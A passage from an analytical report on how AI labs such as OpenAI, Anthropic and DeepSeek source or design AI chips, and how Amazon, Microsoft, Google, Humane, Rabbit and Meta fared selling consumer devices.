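| Architecture | Nvidia | OpenAI |
| Turning it into silicon | Nvidia | Broadcom |
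| Network switches | Mostly Nvidia | Broadcom |
| Wafers | TSMC | TSMC |
| HBM | The same three makers | The same three makers |
| Money up front | Usually a cloud company | Broadcom's lenders, perhaps Microsoft |
| Chips for training | Nvidia and others | Nvidia and others |

OpenAI takes over one row of the table, and Broadcom takes over two. Broadcom's semiconductor business had a gross margin of about 67% in the quarter it reported in September, compared with 75% for Nvidia as a whole. At those margins, Nvidia would charge about $20,000 for a chip that cost $5,000 to produce, and Broadcom would charge about $15,000, a saving of about a quarter. Thuener says custom chips are pulling down Broadcom's average margin, so the real saving is probably larger.

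Much of the training work also still runs on Nvidia's chips. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which trains models, was likely to use Nvidia's chips almost exclusively (Mims, 2025, *OpenAI Wants City-Sized AI Supercomputers. First It Needs Custom Chips*).

OpenAI does gain a second supplier, which is worth having in a shortage even at the same price. TSMC and the memory makers allocate capacity to Broadcom separately from Nvidia, so OpenAI can now draw on both allocations. If Nvidia sells out, OpenAI can still get Jalapeño chips, and if Jalapeño is late, it can still rent GPUs. The second supplier doesn't help if the shortage is at a stage of production that both chips share. An earthquake in Taiwan or a fault at a memory factory would delay both Jalapeño and Nvidia's Rubin.

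Replacing Broadcom could also cause delays. Tan said on the September call that Broadcom is already shipping its version of the newest TPU, while MediaTek, Google's second design partner, is not, despite having started earlier. He has an obvious interest in making that comparison, but a lab would have to consider the risk of a similar delay. OpenAI is unlikely to have an alternative to Broadcom before the end of the decade, because its second chip is close to tape-out with Broadcom and its third is in development there.

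An analyst from Bank of America also asked Tan how much control the labs have over which chips they use, since they rely on cloud companies for land, power and buildings. Tan conceded that the labs depend on cloud companies for now, but he expects both to run their own data centres eventually. Until then, a cloud company has some say in whether Jalapeño gets installed, and OpenAI might own few of the chips it designed.

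### Owning the factory: Musk's Terafab

A lab could end its dependence on TSMC only by making chips itself. OpenAI considered building its own factories but chose to focus on design because of the cost and time, according to Fortune (2024). Elon Musk decided differently, telling Tesla's shareholders in November 2025 that even his suppliers' best-case output wouldn't meet the company's needs. He proposed a factory called Terafab that would start at about 100,000 wafers a month and grow to a million. He later said it should make processors and memory and package them together, all in the United States.

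Musk launched Terafab in March 2026 as a joint project of Tesla and SpaceX, which had merged with his AI company, xAI. Intel joined in April. Early press reports put the cost at $20–25 billion. In May, a public notice in Texas listed a SpaceX chip plant at $55 billion at first and up to $119 billion with later phases.

The higher figures are easier to believe. IBS, the consultancy behind the chip-design estimates, has estimated that a 2-nanometre factory making 50,000 wafers a month costs about $28 billion. At that rate, Musk's starting size would cost about $56 billion and a million wafers a month about $560 billion, excluding the memory lines.

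Besides money, a new chip factory needs lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and its engineers have to tune hundreds of manufacturing steps before most of the chips work. TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and reached volume production there around the end of 2024, using a process it had already mastered in Taiwan. On a similar timetable, Terafab wouldn't produce chips in volume until about 2030. Intel's experience should help, though Intel has had years of trouble with its own advanced processes. Samsung already makes both processors and HBM, but has at times fallen behind TSMC in processors and SK Hynix in HBM. Rather than wait for Terafab, Tesla has contracted with Samsung and TSMC for its next chips.

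Most labs also don't need enough chips to justify owning a modern factory. OpenAI's 10-gigawatt plan needs about 8 million processors, or some 200,000 wafers. Terafab at its starting size would make that many in two months. If OpenAI owned such a factory, it would then have to find other uses for the $56 billion plant or sell capacity to its competitors. Musk is counting on cars, humanoid robots and satellites to use Terafab's capacity, and his companies would have to build far more of them than they do today.

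## Labs that rent their chips: Anthropic and others

Anthropic has never produced a chip and rents most of its computing, yet it had revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its Claude models compete with those of OpenAI and Google, so a lab can evidently become a leader using other companies' hardware. But Anthropic has signed enormous contracts to use that hardware, and in August 2026 it confirmed that it would also design a chip.

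### Running one model on three kinds of chip

Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. The company argues that using several kinds of chip lets it match each job to the one that suits it and makes its service more dependable for customers. Amazon remains its main cloud provider and training partner. SemiAnalysis expected Amazon's largest campus for this work to hold just under a million Trainium2 chips.

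Anthropic also wrote software that assigns jobs to chips, including some AMD GPUs, across its cloud providers. The company said this took "years of significant investment to build" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Engineers also have to write and tune kernels for each kind of chip and make sure Claude answers equally well on all of them.

Running a model reliably on rented chips can be difficult. In August and September 2025, some users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic published an account that traced the problem to three overlapping bugs, two of which affected TPUs. One of these was a bad setting on the TPU servers that occasionally made Claude put Thai or Chinese characters into an English answer.

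The other TPU bug affected how Claude picks each token from a shortlist of the most probable ones. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens first, and the program sometimes dropped the most probable one. Anthropic's engineers had a workaround, but when they replaced it with what they thought was a proper fix, they exposed a fault in the TPU compiler that gave wrong results only under certain conditions. They eventually switched to an exact method that runs slightly slower.

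Anthropic needed several weeks to sort out the bugs, partly because they produced different symptoms on different platforms. A lab with one kind of chip also gets compiler bugs but has fewer places to look for them. OpenAI will have the same problem as Anthropic once it runs ChatGPT on both Jalapeño and GPUs.

### Changing hardware in a hurry: DeepSeek and Huawei

Anthropic had years to learn its suppliers' chips, but the Chinese lab DeepSeek tried to switch chips much faster. It had trained its best-known models on Nvidia GPUs, but American export controls limit which ones it can buy, and Chinese officials have encouraged companies to use domestic chips instead.

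The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its next big model on Ascend chips from the Chinese company Huawei. Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's office to help, but they never completed a successful training run. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training, kept Ascend for inference, and missed its planned May release. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, who blamed unstable chips, slow links between them and weaker software.

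Training was harder to move because thousands of chips must stay synchronized for weeks, so one fault can stop them all. Inference needs only enough chips to hold the model, and an operator can send a failed request to another machine. DeepSeek made faster progress with inference, partly by adapting its models. The model version it released in August 2025 used a number format it had chosen for the next generation of Chinese chips. When DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model in April 2026, Huawei announced that Ascend systems could run the model.

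Training on Huawei's Ascend chips is possible, at least for smaller models. Zhipu, another Chinese lab, announced in January 2026 that it had trained an image generator entirely on them. That model has about 16 billion weights, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek-V3.

A lab's first chip will probably be more like Ascend than like a TPU, which Google had improved for years before Anthropic used it in volume. Its software will be new and unfamiliar to the researchers. OpenAI has limited Jalapeño to inference, which avoids the kind of work that DeepSeek and Huawei failed to do on Ascend.

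### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its public share offering, on October 26 and amended it in November with more detail about its contracts. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) sets out the minimum payments to the three big cloud companies.

| Supplier | Main chips | Minimum payment | Period | If Anthropic needs less |
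| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | TPUs | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | It pays the shortfall |
| Amazon | Trainium | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | It pays the shortfall, and can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract |
| Microsoft | Nvidia GPUs | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | It can cancel only if Microsoft breaks the contract, or for capacity Microsoft hasn't delivered |

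Google has also agreed to supply more TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated cost of $125–150 billion. The table doesn't include this agreement.

The three minimums come to about $34 billion a year if spread evenly over each contract. Forlini reports that Anthropic has also signed deals with SpaceX, now merged with xAI, for up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029. If Anthropic used all that capacity, it would pay SpaceX about $33 billion a year, nearly as much as the three cloud minimums combined. SpaceX and Microsoft both supply Nvidia GPUs, so Anthropic still depends heavily on Nvidia even though it also uses Google's and Amazon's chips.

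Anthropic's obligations, including equipment purchases and leases, reached $900.9 billion by the amendment of November 10, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic expects to incur about half of that, $451.6 billion, before the end of 2030.

### Suppliers that are also competitors

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic computing, own stakes in it, buy its models and compete with it. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the three companies could put their own computing needs first, and could learn things about its business that would help them compete. Even if Google acts in good faith, in a shortage it has to choose between its own Gemini models and Anthropic's Claude.

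Anthropic leases data centres and equipment itself through a programme it calls Anthropic Direct. Partners find the land and power and run the buildings. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, before interest, and reports that Anthropic expects the programme to provide a growing share of its computing. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind leases for five data centres and more than a gigawatt of TPU systems, so at least some of the early equipment uses Google's chips. Investors arranged much of that debt in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue surged. Anthropic Direct should make the company less dependent on renting from cloud providers, but it will still need Google's chips and Broadcom's help.

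### What it gets for using several chips

Anthropic hasn't published the prices it pays, so outsiders can't measure how much it saves by having three kinds of chip to choose from. Its bargaining power is probably greatest before it signs a contract. Afterwards it owes the minimum payment whether or not it uses the capacity, and threatening to move work elsewhere gives it much less leverage until it wants to buy more.

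There is better evidence that using several kinds of chips helps with supply. When Anthropic ran short of computing capacity in 2026, it could rent xAI's Colossus 1 because Claude already ran on Nvidia GPUs. A lab that had tuned its models only for TPUs would have needed months of work before it could use Colossus 1.

All three kinds of chip that Anthropic uses still depend on TSMC and the same HBM makers. Converge Digest therefore overstates the case when it argues that Anthropic no longer depends on any single supply-chain bottleneck.

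Anthropic also has some influence over chips it doesn't own. Futurum Group's *Is Anthropic’s $100 Billion Pact for AWS Silicon a Bargain* describes engineers at Anthropic and Amazon talking almost daily about matters ranging from small optimisations to the architecture of the next Trainium. Anthropic gets a chip that suits Claude better, while Amazon pays for the design and bears the loss if the chip fails. In return, Anthropic has committed to running its models on Trainium for the next decade, according to Amazon's Andy Jassy, quoted in Anthropic's announcement.

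### A chip team of about 15 people

The press first reported in April 2026 that Anthropic was considering its own chip. *Anthropic builds in-house chip design team* (Wang, 2026) links the plan to a shortage of processors for developing and running Anthropic's models.

Constantin (2026) reported on July 2 in *Anthropic is in talks with Samsung to manufacture a custom AI chip* that the talks were at an early stage and that Anthropic hadn't committed to a design. Less than two weeks later, Zafar (2026) relayed a claim from unnamed sources in *Samsung Reportedly Lands Anthropic as Foundry Customer* that Samsung had won the order and would use its 2-nanometre process. A firm order that early would be surprising, although a lab has to reserve factory space years ahead.

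Anthropic confirmed on August 5 that it was building a chip team. It was looking for engineers who understood both hardware and software, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic builds custom AI chip team amid hardware shortages*. A spokesperson said the company would design the chip together with its future models. Later that month Anthropic hired Amir Salek, who had worked on chips at Google, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Taps Google Chip Veteran as Part of Push Into Hardware* (2026).

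By early November the team had about 15 people, which is small by industry standards. SiMa.ai had 30 when it designed its first chip and still used an outside design partner. A team of 15 could settle on an architecture, but it would almost certainly need a company such as Broadcom to turn it into a chip, unless Claude can do far more of the work than AI has done on other chips.

SiliconANGLE reported that an Anthropic job advertisement describes simulated environments in which Claude would learn to test chip designs, with an emphasis on formal verification. Software can check whether a formal proof is correct, which would give Claude a clear signal to learn from, but an accelerator's arithmetic blocks remain hard to verify with formal tools.

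Anthropic's engineers estimate that Claude could make their chip design process shorter than Nvidia's and AMD's, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discusses Claude’s Role in Its Custom Chip Engineering* (2026). This is weak evidence because the engineers had to estimate their competitors' schedules as well as their own, and they haven't finished a chip. Anthropic also seems to have wanted to impress investors, judging by the headline of the original report, The Information's *Anthropic Touts Claude’s Chip Design Skills to IPO Investors*.

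It isn't clear what work the chip will do. SiliconANGLE thought it would probably handle inference, like Jalapeño, but 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic is using Claude to design its own AI chips* (2026) relays The Information's report that Anthropic wants chips to train Claude as well as run it. Anthropic hasn't disclosed the design's progress, a production date, a design partner or a budget.

OpenAI taped out Jalapeño about 16 months after its first hires and expects most of the production to come more than three years after those hires. As a rough guide, if Anthropic kept the same pace starting in August 2026, it would tape out around the end of 2027 and have chips in volume in late 2029.

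### How much its own chip could save

A chip for inference alone would address a smaller part of Anthropic's costs than of OpenAI's. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Downing reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) that less than a third of this went to serving customers. Most of the rest paid for research, including training. OpenAI used about half of its capacity for inference in 2025.

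Even so, Anthropic's potential savings are large enough to pay for a chip design. Its computing and infrastructure cost $9.86 billion in the third quarter. If a third of that went on serving customers, inference would cost about $13 billion a year. A chip that cut this by 10% would save $1.3 billion a year, more than the $1 billion that a first design and its software might cost. But Anthropic would have to save that 10% on what it pays for TPUs and Trainium, which may already be cheaper than Nvidia's GPUs. OpenAI could achieve savings more easily because it still rents mostly Nvidia chips.

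Anthropic's contracts are a bigger obstacle. If it moved work from Google to its own chip and fell below the minimum, it would pay for both the chip and the TPUs it had stopped using. Its own chip can therefore save money only on work beyond what it has already contracted for. The $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030 averages about $106 billion a year, around 2.7 times Anthropic's third-quarter spending rate. The comparison is rough because the obligations include buildings and equipment that will last for years, but a chip arriving in 2029 would probably save money only if demand grew well beyond today's level. Leased data centres may help, since Anthropic could put its own chips into a building when the first set of equipment wears out.

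### Whether renting stays affordable

Anthropic has managed the cost of renting chips so far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that the company had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and still held about $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. Serving customers cost less than $3 billion in those six months, while revenue was about $16 billion.

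Computing and infrastructure costs have since risen from 48 cents per dollar of revenue in the second quarter to 58 cents in the third, when revenue rose 47% and the computing bill rose 77%. If most of the increase went to research, Anthropic could slow that spending. If inference is getting more expensive to supply, growth won't solve the problem, because every new customer adds to the bill. The quarterly totals don't separate the two, and a record from a period when research dominated spending can't show whether renting will stay affordable once inference dominates.

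The contracts also bind Anthropic for much longer than its customers are bound to it. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that those customers can leave at any time. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans for a low-growth case, near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it can still pay if demand disappoints. If growth were even lower, Anthropic would have more rented chips than it could use and little reason to finish a chip of its own.

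## Software and internet firms that sold devices: Amazon, Microsoft and Google

Amazon, Microsoft and Google have sold consumer devices for years, without the in-house demand that supports their data-centre chips. All three started from software or online services, as a lab would, but had far more money than a lab has. They have produced a few lasting devices and some very expensive failures.

### Cheap devices that sell something else

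Amazon's Kindle e-reader, launched in 2007, is the clearest success. Its paper-like screen and long battery life make it better than a phone for reading a whole book. Publishers supplied the ebooks, and Amazon already sold books to the people most likely to want a Kindle. *Alexa Is in Millions of Households—and Amazon Is Losing Billions*, a Wall Street Journal investigation (Kanebridge News, 2024), reports that the Kindle is profitable and that people who buy one are very likely to buy ebooks for it. *Amazon introduces a completely redesigned Kindle family* (Keith, October 2026) reports three consecutive years of double-digit growth, but Keith is an Amazon vice president, and Amazon doesn't publish how many Kindles it sells.

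Microsoft's Xbox games console makes money in a similar way. Console makers often sell the machine near or below cost and take a share of the price of every game. Game studios quickly began making games for the Xbox, partly because many already used Microsoft's programming tools for PC games. Even so, the division that made the first Xbox, launched in 2001, lost roughly $4 billion in about four years.

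Microsoft's second console, the Xbox 360, had a serious hardware fault. As the graphics chip heated and cooled, tiny connections in its package cracked and the console stopped working. In July 2007 Microsoft extended the warranty to three years and took a charge of more than $1 billion, or about $90 for each of the 11.6 million consoles it had shipped. It could afford this because it made about $14 billion in profit that year, mostly from Windows and Office. It went on to sell more than 84 million Xbox 360s.

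Amazon also hoped to make its money after the sale with the Echo speaker, which it introduced in 2014 with the Alexa voice assistant. It sold Echos at or below cost and expected owners to shop by voice. Owners mostly set alarms and checked the weather, which earned Amazon nothing. Internal documents that the Journal obtained show that the whole devices business lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021. It lost more than $5 billion in 2018, when Amazon as a whole had an operating income of $12.4 billion.

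Many people bought the Echo, and more than 500 million devices with Alexa were in use by 2024, but Amazon lacked a product that their owners wanted to buy through them. By contrast, more than half of the people who buy a doorbell from Ring, the video doorbell company that Amazon bought in 2018, also pay for a security subscription, and Ring is profitable.

An internal measure called downstream impact made the Echo's losses easier to justify. Amazon's economists estimated how much more a customer would spend with the company after buying a device, and the devices team credited that spending to the device. This worked for the Kindle because its link to ebook sales was strong. For the Echo, the team tended to use the top of the estimated range. Two teams could also count the same money. If a customer bought an Echo and a Fire TV streaming stick and then joined Prime, Amazon's membership scheme,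 both teams could claim part of the Prime fee.

A lab that sells a device to attract subscribers could make the same mistake. Many of the first buyers would probably be subscribers already, so the lab should count only the people who wouldn't have subscribed without the device.

*Amazon Devices Did Not Fail Due to DSI*, a reply to the Journal's article, argues that the newspaper missed a more strategic reason for the spending, which was Amazon's bet that voice would become a new computing platform, as the smartphone had. That would explain why Amazon accepted losses for so long. But a platform needs other companies' products that people use regularly, and Echo owners mostly used a few simple free functions.

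Amazon now has another chance to earn money from the speakers. In early 2025 it announced Alexa+, a generative AI version of the assistant, which it included in Prime and priced at $19.99 a month for everyone else. An Amazon executive said in January 2026 that 97% of the devices the company had ever shipped could run it, according to Storyboard18's *97% Amazon devices compatible with Alexa+ as company pushes AI assistant adoption*. The old losses therefore gave Amazon a very large audience for the new service. However, a generative answer costs more to produce than a weather report, and Prime members pay nothing extra for it.

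Amazon can afford to wait for the result. It reported operating income of $28.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, about as much as the devices business lost in those five years. But it is still cutting costs there. Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cuts more jobs, in devices unit, after flurry of product rollouts* (2026) reports that Amazon cut about 250 jobs in the unit in October.

### Phones and tablets without the apps

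Amazon's Fire Phone, released in July 2014, competed directly with the iPhone and phones running Google's Android. It used Amazon's own version of Android, without Google's apps or app store, so buyers had far fewer apps to choose from. Its main novelties were a three-dimensional screen effect, which used four cameras to follow the user's head, and a button that identified products so that the user could buy them from Amazon. Few people needed the three-dimensional effect, and the button was more useful to Amazon than to its customers.

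Amazon's Fire phone started at $199 with a two-year contract, the same as a new iPhone. Within about two months, Amazon had cut the price to 99 cents. In October it took a charge of about $170 million, mainly for unsold phones and commitments to suppliers, and still had $83 million of phones in stock, according to Seetharaman's *Amazon Reports $170 Million Writedown Due to Unsold 'Fire' Phones*. Tom's Guide's *Amazon's secret project just leaked* puts total sales at fewer than 140,000, so the charge was more than $1,200 per phone sold.

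The Fire Phone's failure barely affected Amazon's main business. Amazon (2014) reported a quarterly loss of $136 million before stock-based pay and some other costs, and would have made a small profit on that measure without the charge for the phone. Amazon stopped selling the phone within 14 months of its launch, according to Republic World's *Amazon Reportedly Plans Smartphone Comeback With AI Focus* (2026).

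Amazon seems to have learned from this. Its earlier tablets came with its own, smaller app store, but *Introducing all-new Amazon Alexa Tablets* (Keith, 2026) announced tablets with Google's full app store. Reuters reported in March 2026 that Amazon was developing another phone, built around Alexa. In May, Panos Panay, who runs the devices business, said a new phone wasn't the goal (Ars Technica, *Amazon devices chief says a new smartphone is “just not the goal”*, 2026).

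Microsoft had the same trouble with its first tablet, the Surface RT, although it made the world's most widely used PC software. The tablet, launched in October 2012, had an Arm processor like those in phones, and programs written for ordinary Windows PCs didn't run on it. Owners could use only the new apps in Microsoft's store, and there were few of them. In July 2013 Microsoft cut the price by $150 to $349, according to Datamation. Microsoft (2013) recorded a $900 million charge for the unsold tablets and parts. Its revenue from all Surface tablets in their first eight months was only $853 million.

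Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, expected the lower price to speed up sales of the Surface RT, but the company stopped making that kind of tablet in early 2015. The more expensive Surface Pro, which ran ordinary Windows programs, did much better. Microsoft reported Surface revenue of $3.6 billion in the year to June 2015. The two lines came from the same company and looked alike, so the software is probably the main reason for the difference. The Surface Pro could also replace a laptop, which made its higher price easier to accept.

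Microsoft never attracted enough apps to its phones. Developers wrote for the iPhone and Android first because most users were there, and users avoided Windows phones because the phones lacked apps. Nokia made about nine in ten Windows phones, so Microsoft agreed in 2013 to buy Nokia's phone business for about $7.2 billion. The deal gave Microsoft factories and engineers but gave developers no new reason to write for Windows phones.

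Microsoft completed its purchase of Nokia's phone business in April 2014 and wrote off $7.5 billion of it 15 months later (Microsoft, 2015). Restructuring and integration costs brought the quarter's charges to $8.4 billion, which turned what would have been an operating profit of about $6.3 billion into a loss of $2.1 billion. The company also cut 7,800 jobs, mostly in phones, according to eWeek's *$7.5 Billion Nokia Write-Down Slashes Microsoft’s Q4 Earnings* (2015). Microsoft had been making phone software for more than a decade, so lack of patience doesn't explain the failure.

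### Competing with partners

Google avoids the app problem because it owns Android. It gives the software to phone makers such as Samsung and earns money when their customers search and see adverts. But if Google sells its own phone, it competes with these phone makers.

Google took that risk in 2012, when it bought the phone maker Motorola Mobility. Larry Page, its chief executive at the time, wrote that Motorola's patents would help protect Android from Microsoft and Apple. Less than two years later, Google agreed to sell the phone business to the Chinese company Lenovo. Fortune (2014) contrasted the $12.5 billion Google paid with the $2.91 billion it would get back. That comparison makes the deal look worse than it was, because Google had also acquired Motorola's cash and a television set-top box business, which it sold separately. The table combines the breakdown of the price in The Next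 Web (2012) with figures from Google's annual report for 2014.

| Item | Billions of dollars |
| --- | --- |
| Purchase price, May 2012 | −12.4 |
| Cash that came with Motorola | +2.9 |
| Sale of the set-top-box business, 2013 | +2.6 |
| Sale of the phone business, 2014 | +2.9 |
| Phone business's losses before tax, 2012–14 | −2.7 |
| Net cost | −6.7 |

Google kept most of Motorola's patents. It had valued the patents and technology at $5.5 billion when it bought the company. If they were worth that much, Google lost about $1.2 billion on Motorola. But that valuation was probably too high. In 2013 an American judge decided that Microsoft owed about $1.8 million a year for one group of Motorola's patents, after Motorola had asked for about $4 billion. Google also wrote down a related licensing asset by $378 million in 2014.

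Marketing Dive's *Dropping Motorola frees up Google to fix mobile monetization, manufacturer relationships* presented the sale of Motorola as a chance for Google to repair relations with other phone makers, a benefit that doesn't appear in the accounts. Google nevertheless returned to phones in 2016 with the Pixel, its own design. After ten years, the Pixel accounts for about 1.1% of the world's smartphone shipments, according to IDC's *Google's Pixel Strategy Isn't About Winning Share* (2026).

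IDC doesn't expect Google to spend heavily to raise the Pixel's small market share, because that would put it in more direct competition with Samsung and Android's other phone makers. IDC describes the Pixel as closer to a halo product that shows what good software and AI can do on a phone. By that standard, the Pixel can be worthwhile even with a tiny share. But this is IDC's interpretation of the Pixel's purpose, and Google doesn't publish the phone's profits or losses, so outsiders can't tell what it costs the company.

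The Pixel may be growing, though estimates disagree. Counterpoint Research found that shipments rose 16% in the second quarter of 2026 while the market shrank by 11% (TechCentral.ie, *Google Pixel keeps growing in a declining market*, 2026). Those figures imply that the Pixel's share rose by about 30%, but IDC found that its share was roughly flat. In the United States, where Apple and Samsung together have 84% of the market, Pixel shipments fell 7% in the first quarter, according to the research firm Omdia (Android Authority, 2026).

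Microsoft also competed with its partners when it began selling the Surface, since other companies made nearly all Windows PCs. The head of the Taiwanese PC maker Acer publicly urged Microsoft to reconsider. The PC makers complained but went on selling Windows machines because they had no good alternative. Phone makers such as Samsung and HTC, however, could use Android without paying a licence fee, so Microsoft had little hope of keeping them once it owned Nokia's phone business.

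### Google Glass

Google Glass was a pair of glasses with a small display above one eye, a camera and voice control. Google sold it to selected early users for $1,500 from 2013 and to the American public from May 2014. It showed messages and directions and took pictures, all of which phones could already do. Other people worried that wearers were filming them, and some bars and restaurants banned it.

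Developers lost interest too. In November 2014 Reuters contacted 16 companies that had been making apps for Glass, and nine had stopped, mostly because the device had too few customers or could do too little. Google ended consumer sales in January 2015. It never published sales figures or the cost of the project.

Glass then found modest use in factories, warehouses and hospitals, and Google sold a version for businesses from 2017 to 2023. Workers there wanted to read instructions with both hands free, which is hard to do with a phone, and their employers could decide who wore the camera and where.

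### What separated the devices that lasted

The table sets out the conditions that seem to have mattered for each device.

| Device | A use that phones or PCs served badly | Other companies' apps or content | Income beyond the device | How long it lasted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kindle | Reading for hours | Ebooks | Ebook sales | Since 2007 |
| Xbox | Games on a television | Games | Games and subscriptions | Since 2001 |
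| Echo | Hands-free alarms and music | Many, little used | Little so far | Since 2014 |
| Fire Phone | None that buyers wanted | Few | Shopping, as planned | 14 months |
| Surface RT | Little | Few | Little | About 2 years |
| Surface Pro | Tablet and laptop in one | All Windows programs | Windows and Office | Since 2013 |
| Nokia phones | None | Too few | Little | About 2 years under Microsoft |
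| Motorola phones | None | All Android apps | Google's adverts | About 2 years under Google |
| Glass | Hands-free work | Few | None | Under 2 years for consumers |
| Pixel | None | All Android apps | Google's adverts | Since 2016 |

Devices with a distinct use did best overall, but the Echo had one and still lost billions because nobody paid much for it. The Kindle and Xbox had a distinct use, and their makers also had something to sell to owners afterwards. Apps were essential for phones and tablets, which people buy to do many things, but mattered much less for the Kindle.

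These categories are easier to fill in once the outcome is known. In 2014 someone could reasonably have listed the Fire Phone's shopping button as a new use and doubted that people would want a speaker in the kitchen. The ten devices are also too few and too different to show how much each condition contributed.

### Why the same companies did better with chips

Amazon bought Annapurna Labs, the start-up behind its data-centre chips, three months after taking a charge on the Fire Phone. The reported price was about twice the charge. Unlike the phone, Annapurna's networking chips did not depend on consumers choosing them or developers writing apps for them.

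Consumer devices and in-house chips also fail differently. Much of the Fire Phone and Surface RT charges came from parts and stock that Amazon and Microsoft had ordered before they knew how well the devices would sell, and Microsoft had to repair Xbox 360s for millions of owners. Meta, by contrast, could drop its first accelerator after a small trial.

On the other hand, a custom chip can save only part of what the company already spends on computing, while a popular device can bring in new customers and a new source of income, as the Xbox did for Microsoft. Microsoft also sold consoles and Surface tablets successfully for years before it put a Maia accelerator into a major product, which shows that a company can be better at devices than at chips. A good chip would therefore be weak evidence that a lab's device will sell.

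### How often new devices fail

These cases don't show how often devices fail, because people remember the Kindle for its success and the Fire Phone for its severe failure, while hundreds of ordinary products disappear with little notice. Amazon withdrew Glow, a video-calling device for children, in 2022, about a year after launching it. It discontinued its Halo fitness tracker in 2023 and the business version of its Astro home robot in 2024. Astro cost more than $1 billion to develop, according to Kanebridge News, yet few people outside the industry have heard of it.

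A fairer method is to track every product launched in a given period. *Amazon Devices Did Not Fail Due to DSI* comes close. It reports that by 2024 Amazon had cancelled or scaled back half the devices in a group photograph of its autumn 2021 range. That count includes the forgettable products, but it covers only one company's range in one year, shortly before chief executive Andy Jassy began cutting unprofitable devices.

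Broader studies of product failure don't report separate results for consumer hardware made by large technology companies. A 2013 review of research on new products by George Castellion and Stephen Markham found failure rates of around 40%, well below the 80% or more that people often quote. The products came from many industries, and the companies themselves usually decided what counted as failure.

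Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania surveyed more than 47,000 backers on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and estimated in 2015 that about 9% of funded projects never delivered what they promised. Many of those projects were gadgets, but Mollick measured whether backers received the products, which is a much easier test than whether the public kept buying them.

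## Devices sold on their AI, and OpenAI's planned speaker

Most of the devices that Amazon, Microsoft and Google sold had a familiar purpose, such as reading or playing games. Other companies have since tried to sell devices whose main appeal is an AI assistant, as OpenAI plans to do. The start-ups Humane and Rabbit struggled to keep people using theirs, while Meta and its partner EssilorLuxottica have sold millions of smart glasses.

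### Humane's AI Pin

Imran Chaudhri and Bethany Bongiorno, who had both worked on the iPhone at Apple, founded Humane in 2018. They raised about $230 million from investors, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The company's only product, the AI Pin, was a small square computer that attached magnetically to clothing. It had a camera, a microphone, a speaker and, instead of a screen, a laser that could project text onto the wearer's palm. The wearer asked questions aloud, and AI models in data centres produced the answers.

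Humane wanted the pin to do much of a phone's work, so it gave each one its own phone number and mobile connection. The pin cost $699 plus $24 a month. When it reached customers in April 2024, reviewers complained that it answered slowly, often got things wrong, overheated and ran out of battery. Marques Brownlee, who has one of the largest audiences of any technology reviewer, called it the worst product he had ever reviewed.

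Citing internal sales data, The Verge reported in August 2024 that Humane had shipped about 10,000 pins, against a first-year target of 100,000. Between May and August customers returned more pins than they bought, and only about 7,000 were still with their owners. Humane couldn't resell the returned pins because its mobile carrier had no way to assign them to new users. In October Humane recalled the charging case because the battery could catch fire.

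In February 2025 HP agreed to buy Humane's software and patents and hire most of its staff for $116 million, about half of what investors had put into the company. HP didn't want the pin. Humane switched off its servers ten days later, and the pins lost nearly all their functions. Only people who had bought one in the previous 90 days could get a refund.

### Rabbit's R1

Rabbit's R1 was an orange handheld device with a small screen, a camera and a scroll wheel. At $199 with no subscription, it was much cheaper than the AI Pin. Rabbit announced it in January 2024 and promised that its AI would operate apps for the user, for example to order a meal or a taxi. The first 10,000 units sold out within a day.

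When the R1 arrived that spring, it could operate only four services. Android Authority showed that the device's software was essentially an Android app and got it running on an ordinary phone. Rabbit objected that the phone version lacked important parts of the system, but many reviewers had already asked why the product wasn't an app.

By September 2024 Rabbit had sold about 100,000 R1s, and its founder, Jesse Lyu, told Fast Company that about 5,000 people were using one every day. Even if the true figure was 20,000, four out of five buyers weren't using theirs on a typical day. The R1 failed on continued use, though a lab that judged it by its launch would have counted it a success because Rabbit sold ten times as many devices as Humane. Rabbit has kept updating the software, but it charges no subscription, so it earns nothing more from the people who still use the device.

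### Meta's smart glasses

Meta makes its glasses with EssilorLuxottica, the French-Italian company that owns Ray-Ban and Oakley and runs about 18,000 shops, including Sunglass Hut and LensCrafters. The Ray-Ban Meta glasses, released in October 2023, started at $299. They look like ordinary Ray-Bans but have a camera, microphones and small speakers in the frame. They connect to the wearer's phone, so they don't need their own mobile connection or a phone's computing power. Wearers can ask Meta's AI assistant about what the camera sees.

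EssilorLuxottica sold about 2 million pairs of smart glasses by the end of 2024 and more than 7 million in 2025, the year it introduced Oakley versions. If sales had stayed at the 2025 rate, the total would have passed 15 million by late 2026. The company planned to have the capacity to make 10 million pairs a year by the end of 2026.

Meta has lost far more on hardware than these sales could have earned. Its Reality Labs division develops virtual-reality headsets as well as the current glasses and more advanced future ones.

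| Year | Reality Labs' operating loss |
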